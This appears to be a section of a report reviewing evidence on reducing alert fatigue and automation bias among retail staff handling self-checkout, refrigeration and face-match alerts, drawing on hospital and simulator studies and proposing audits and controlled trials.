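A law can require a retailer to have someone check its alerts, but how well that person checks them depends on how the retailer designs the alerts, trains its staff and divides the work. Researchers have tested many ways to improve these, mostly in hospitals for alert fatigue and mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms for automation bias. Some shops have made similar changes, but nobody appears to have tested one there in a controlled experiment.

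### Ranking alerts by severity

If serious alerts look different from the rest, staff don't have to open every alert to find out which ones matter. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two American hospitals that used the same service to detect dangerous drug combinations. Only one displayed the alerts by level of severity. Over a year and 71,350 alerts, staff accepted 29% at that hospital and 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%.

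The 100% is weaker evidence because the hospital made those alerts "hard stops", which block the order. The moderately severe alerts are a better test, and staff accepted 29% of them with ranking and 10% without. But these figures come from two different hospitals, so differences in doctors, patients or software could explain part of the gap. Paterno and colleagues also didn't measure how many alerts staff were right to accept.

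Making an alert harder to dismiss doesn't always change the decision. *Drug Interaction Alerts Overload?* describes doctors who had to get a password from a pharmacist to override an alert. They still overrode alerts at a high rate after hearing the pharmacist's reasons. Some may have been stubborn, but many probably had good grounds.

A shop can use a hard stop, such as a till that refuses to sell a recalled product, when the facts are certain. A hard stop would be a bad idea for a face match, because the associate could not dismiss a wrong match.

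Ranking also creates a risk of automation bias if staff confuse severity with certainty. An alert about a violent person belongs at the top of the list even if the match is weak, but an associate may assume from its position that the match is probably right. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) quotes a clinician who said that for more serious problems "having false positives is tolerable". A false positive in a shop may harm an innocent shopper, whereas one in a hospital mostly takes up some of the clinician's time.

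### Sending fewer alerts

In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore stopped showing alerts about drug interactions of intermediate severity and kept only those about severe interactions. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. Among orders that triggered a single alert, the number of interaction alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461, and the share that staff accepted rose from 2.1% to 3.9%.

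This doesn't show that anyone paid more attention. Suppose staff had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones. The overall rate would have been about 2.1%, and removing the intermediate alerts would have raised it to 3.9% even if nobody behaved differently. The hospital couldn't rule this out, because its earlier data did not separate the two kinds of alert.

Staff did not accept more of the alerts that the change did not alter. Acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. If the change had reduced fatigue, both rates should have risen.

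The number of interaction alerts that staff accepted also fell, from 398 to 175. Some of those 223 fewer alerts may have been useful warnings, but the study didn't measure harm to patients. A retailer that raises its threshold should look at the number of correct alerts staff act on, as well as the percentage.

Briefly delaying an alarm can reduce the number of alarms without hiding lasting problems. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt at the Mayo Clinic to reduce alarms about babies' blood oxygen. Many of these alarms stopped by themselves, and of the 131 that team members watched, 128 required no action. The unit widened the alarm limits from 90–95% to 86–97%, increased the delay from 10 to 20 seconds, and tried a new sensor.

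Alarms that stopped by themselves fell from 14 to 5 per patient per hour, and the babies spent about half their time in the target range before and after the change. The unit kept a separate critical alarm for much lower oxygen levels. But the project didn't measure whether staff responded faster to the remaining alarms, and the share of staff who had seen alarm fatigue delay an urgent response barely changed, from 37% to 34%. The average time in range could also stay the same despite a rare, dangerous delay.

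A refrigeration alert is the closest equivalent in a shop, since a cabinet often cools again once someone closes the door. A longer delay before the alert would mean fewer needless visits, but staff would hear about a real fault later. An alert about a person walking in can't be delayed in the same way.

The most drastic change is to switch off a whole type of alert. Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) report in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* that a Japanese university hospital removed two types, which together produced about 13,000 alerts a month. One appeared when a doctor prescribed a "powerful drug", and the other when a prescription contained seven or more drugs, which could reduce the hospital's payment.

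Takizawa and colleagues state in their summary that the change did not significantly alter prescribing, but the share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, which was statistically significant. Prescriptions of powerful drugs became less common over time. The hospital observed no harm to patients from the change. Sparing doctors so many interruptions may well have been worth a small rise in prescriptions with many drugs, but the researchers did not test whether doctors then read the remaining alerts more carefully.

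### Muting repeats

Repeated alerts are a likely cause of fatigue, and a few rules or images may produce a large share of them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) reports that 11 of one institution's 1,500 types of interruptive alert accounted for nearly half of all overrides. A retailer could look for the same pattern before changing the threshold for every store. At Rite Aid, removing the Bronx image would have prevented hundreds of alerts without affecting anyone else on the watchlist.

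Software can also learn which alerts to hold back. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* tested this with reminders about shingles vaccination. In a six-week pilot, the system sent 42.2% fewer reminders, and clinicians responded to about as many per day as before. Their response rate rose only because there were fewer reminders to ignore. The rate gradually fell over the six weeks, which suggests that sending fewer reminders did not prevent habituation.

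The system in this pilot could hold back alerts that clinicians seemed unlikely to accept. This rule is risky for a shop because, if staff wrongly ignore alerts about failed payments, software that learns from their behaviour would stop sending those alerts and the losses would no longer be logged. The software should instead learn from cases that someone has checked.

A less risky rule is to limit repeat alerts but let staff ask for more. *Veterans health administration national cardiac device surveillance program* (2025) describes a service that monitors patients' heart devices. It notifies a clinic up to twice about an episode of irregular heartbeat lasting more than 24 hours, then stops unless the clinic asks to hear about another. The paper doesn't test this rule against alternatives.

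Muting works best when the situation hasn't changed. A second alert about the same empty shelf within ten minutes adds little, but a second unscanned item at the same till may be a new event. Muting face matches can also cause repeated mistakes, because if an associate wrongly dismisses a true match and the system then stops sending alerts for that person, nobody gets another chance to catch the error. Muting alerts for an innocent regular customer would also mean keeping her face on file, even though the muting is meant to protect her.

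### Warnings, prompts and a second person

Turning to automation bias, the crew experiment by Skitka tested three remedies at once. It used the simulated flight task described earlier. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" with every instruction. The students also received one of three kinds of training:

| What the training said | Average wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
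|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the instruments | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| They must check it, and people tend to rely on such aids too much | 2.59 |

Explaining automation bias to students reduced their commission errors by about a third compared with ordinary training. An order to check had no clear effect without that explanation, and neither did the word "Verify". None of the changes reduced omission errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The reduction in commission errors is consistent with that conclusion, since even the best-trained students followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

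The training came just before the task, so the experiment can't show whether its effect would last until an associate's next wrong alert, which might come weeks later. The experiment also suggests that a retailer shouldn't expect much from adding a "please verify" message to a handset.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report an experiment in which pairs made as many omission errors and as many commission errors as people working alone. One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors on a watching task as people working alone.

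But each pair shared one screen, only the pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to do, so they weren't making two separate checks. The result is a reason for caution about adding a busy colleague to a shared task, but it is much weaker evidence about two people who each have to give an answer.

### Two checks, or one check twice

The Foodstuffs section compared two people who judge independently with a pair in which one always follows the other. A formula can also cover the pairs in between. Let a be the share of wrong matches that each would accept alone, and r the correlation between their answers, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. The share that both accept is:

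a² + r × a × (1 − a)

The same formula works for true matches. The table applies it to the first section's example of 3.6 true and 4.0 false alerts a day, with each person accepting 88% of true matches and 31% of false ones, the top of the ranges found in experiments:

| Who checks | True alerts accepted | False alerts accepted | Precision after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 3.2 | 1.2 | 72% |
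| Two, with independent answers | 2.8 | 0.4 | 88% |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 79% |
| Two, where one copies the other | 3.2 | 1.2 | 72% |

If the second checker sees the first answer, r will probably be higher, because she may look only for features that confirm it. Hiding the first answer prevents this and needs a software change but no extra staff. Even two fully independent checkers fall short of the 95% precision that the first section's weighting required before an accusation.

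### Making people accountable

In another experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made students accountable for different parts of their work. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. In a thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins cites this experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but notes that most research on accountability is about people dealing with other people.

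Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for their performance made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful in general. Pilots know that others will examine their mistakes, so a reminder from a researcher may not have added much.

An associate might respond more like the students or more like the pilots. Either way, accountability can encourage accuracy only if her manager reviews confirmed alerts as well as dismissed ones, as the Lisbon example showed. The manager would also have to accept that careful people are sometimes wrong.

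### Showing trainees how the system fails

Telling people that a system can fail has less effect than letting them see it fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*). An aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could make mistakes. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults in training.

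In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard about possible failures, 80% also overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses. At the second miss, the figures were 22% and 18%, so the first group had apparently learned much the same from one failure during the test.

The lesson didn't carry over to a different kind of failure. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, wrong diagnoses during training made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't make them watch more closely when the aid reported nothing.

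A retailer would therefore need to show trainees both a wrong alert and a real event that triggers no alert. For example, a trainer could send a freezer alert for a cabinet that is cold, then ask the trainee to find a warm cabinet with a broken sensor. The evidence comes from very small groups of students tested soon after training, so the size and duration of the effect in a shop are unknown.

Checking isn't always enough either. About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the information they needed to see that it was wrong. They may have misread it, or trusted the aid more than their own reading. That share could be larger for face matches, where the evidence is harder to interpret.

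### Judging first, and showing scores or explanations

Another remedy is to ask people for their own answer before showing them the computer's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other designs that make people think before accepting advice. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which matters if staff can bypass them.

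Every participant in Mueller and colleagues' face-matching experiment gave their own answer first, so the experiment can't show how much answering first helped. It does suggest that answering first may have a drawback, because people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to abandon it when the software is right.

This remedy suits order recommendations, since a manager can enter her own number before seeing the system's. It works less well for face-match alerts because the handset only buzzes when the software has found a match, so the associate knows the software's answer before she sees either picture. A retailer could restore some uncertainty by mixing in pairs that the software had rejected, but this would add work for every real alert.

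Scores and explanations have also had mixed results. In Mueller and colleagues' experiment, similarity scores helped people judge when to trust the software but did not make them more accurate than a verdict alone did. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether or not it was right.

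An explanation is more likely to help if the associate can check it. A clip of a bottle going into a coat lets her judge for herself, while a message that the system detected "suspicious behaviour" only gives her another reason to believe the alert. No published study appears to have compared the two in a shop.

### Planted tests and feedback

At many airports, software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and immediately tells the screener whether she caught them. Screeners see real weapons so rarely that they would otherwise get little practice and almost no feedback. The spacecraft experiment suggests why the added pictures could help, as most students caught the second miss after experiencing the first.

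A shop can test staff for automation bias by planting a wrong alert, and for alert fatigue by planting a real event. For example, a mystery shopper could leave one item unscanned to see whether the attendant answers the alert. Staff should learn the result immediately, while they still remember what they saw.

Planted tests can make staff trust real alerts less. The average Foodstuffs store received about ten face-match alerts a month during its trial, and staff confirmed about seven. One planted mismatch a month would reduce the share of correct alerts from 70% to 64%, which is probably harmless. With several a week, staff would learn that most alerts are wrong. They might also assume that a real alert about a violent person was another test. A retailer needs to keep tests infrequent and end each one before anyone approaches a real shopper or calls the police.

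### An audit of dismissed alerts

Retailers can learn a lot from ordinary alerts too, provided that they sample them properly. Suppose a reviewer randomly selects 60 alerts that staff dismissed and finds that five were correct. The estimated error rate is 5 / 60, or about 8%. A sample this small leaves a wide margin, which Wilson's formula for a 95% interval gives as:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

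Here p is 5/60, n is 60 and z is 1.96, so the interval runs from about 4% to 18%. The manager can conclude that fewer than half the dismissals were wrong, but can't tell whether the problem is small or fairly serious. With 20 errors in a sample of 240, the interval would narrow to about 5% to 13%.

Dismissals are only one place where errors occur. The table extends the example to a month at a store's self-checkouts, again with invented numbers.

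| What the reviewer samples | Total in the month | Sample | Errors in the sample | Estimated errors in the month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts staff acted on | 400 | 60 | 15 false alarms | 100 | 63 to 149 |
| Alerts staff dismissed | 600 | 60 | 5 real missed scans | 50 | 22 to 108 |
| Transactions with no alert | 40,000 | 200 | 2 real missed scans | 400 | 110 to 1,430 |

If the manager looks only at the alerts staff acted on, she learns that 75% were right. If she also looks at the alerts they dismissed, she finds that they dealt with 300 of the 350 missed scans that triggered an alert, or 86%. But the system probably overlooked about 400 more, so the store dealt with only 300 of 750, or 40%. Without that estimate, she might blame her staff for losses the cameras never detected, or raise the threshold when the system already misses too much.

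To measure how often a face-matching system misses people on the watchlist, a store would have to add consenting volunteers to the list and count how often the system recognises them. The store cannot count misses among ordinary shoppers, because nobody knows which of them are on the list.

Reviewers shouldn't know whether the associate acted on an alert or dismissed it, because that could influence their own judgement. They should also sample each type of alert separately, because a combined error rate can hide differences between types. A study summarised in PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* found that doctors were nearly always right to override duplicate-drug and allergy alerts, but mostly wrong to override alerts about a patient's age or kidney function.

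An audit can also show that staff who override most alerts are not at fault. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a hospital where doctors overrode 88.2% of very severe alerts. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of them.

The review *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) advises managers to track several measures instead of a single override rate. For a shop, a short list would be:

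- how many alerts of each type reach each associate, and how long she takes to answer
- the share of alerts that are correct, according to the audit
- the share of dismissals that are wrong
- the estimated number of events that triggered no alert
- the share of planted tests that staff answer correctly
- how many people staff approach, and how many of those are the wrong person.

### Remedies that get in each other's way

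Several of these changes take time, which overloaded staff lack. The self-checkout attendant in the earlier example needed 48 minutes to inspect a busy hour's alerts properly but had only 40. If she also had to record her own judgement before seeing the system's, at ten seconds per alert, she would need nearly 11 minutes more. She would probably start entering arbitrary judgements just to reach the next screen. Reducing the number of alerts first would make this step more likely to work.

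But sending fewer wrong alerts can make staff worse at noticing those that remain, as the experiments with rare mismatches showed. Planted tests might offset this by showing staff more mismatches, but they also add back some of the false alarms that the retailer has just removed. The extra false alarms would be easily manageable in a store with two alerts a week, but not in one with two a minute.

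Privacy rules can also limit audits, as at Foodstuffs North Island, which deletes face images at midnight. Keeping a small random sample for longer would make the audit easier, but it would also mean keeping pictures of innocent people.

There is little evidence from retail on any of these remedies, and the Foodstuffs trial can't separate the effects of the changes made during it. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), even the hospital studies of ranking alerts, requiring reasons for overrides and using machine learning to suppress alerts mostly show that each is feasible at a single site.

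A chain with 50 stores could run a better test than most of these. It could have the two checkers answer separately in 25 randomly chosen stores, leave the other 25 as they are, and send the same planted mismatches to both groups. Two tests per store per month would give 300 results from each group after six months, and the chain could compare how many wrong matches staff accepted.
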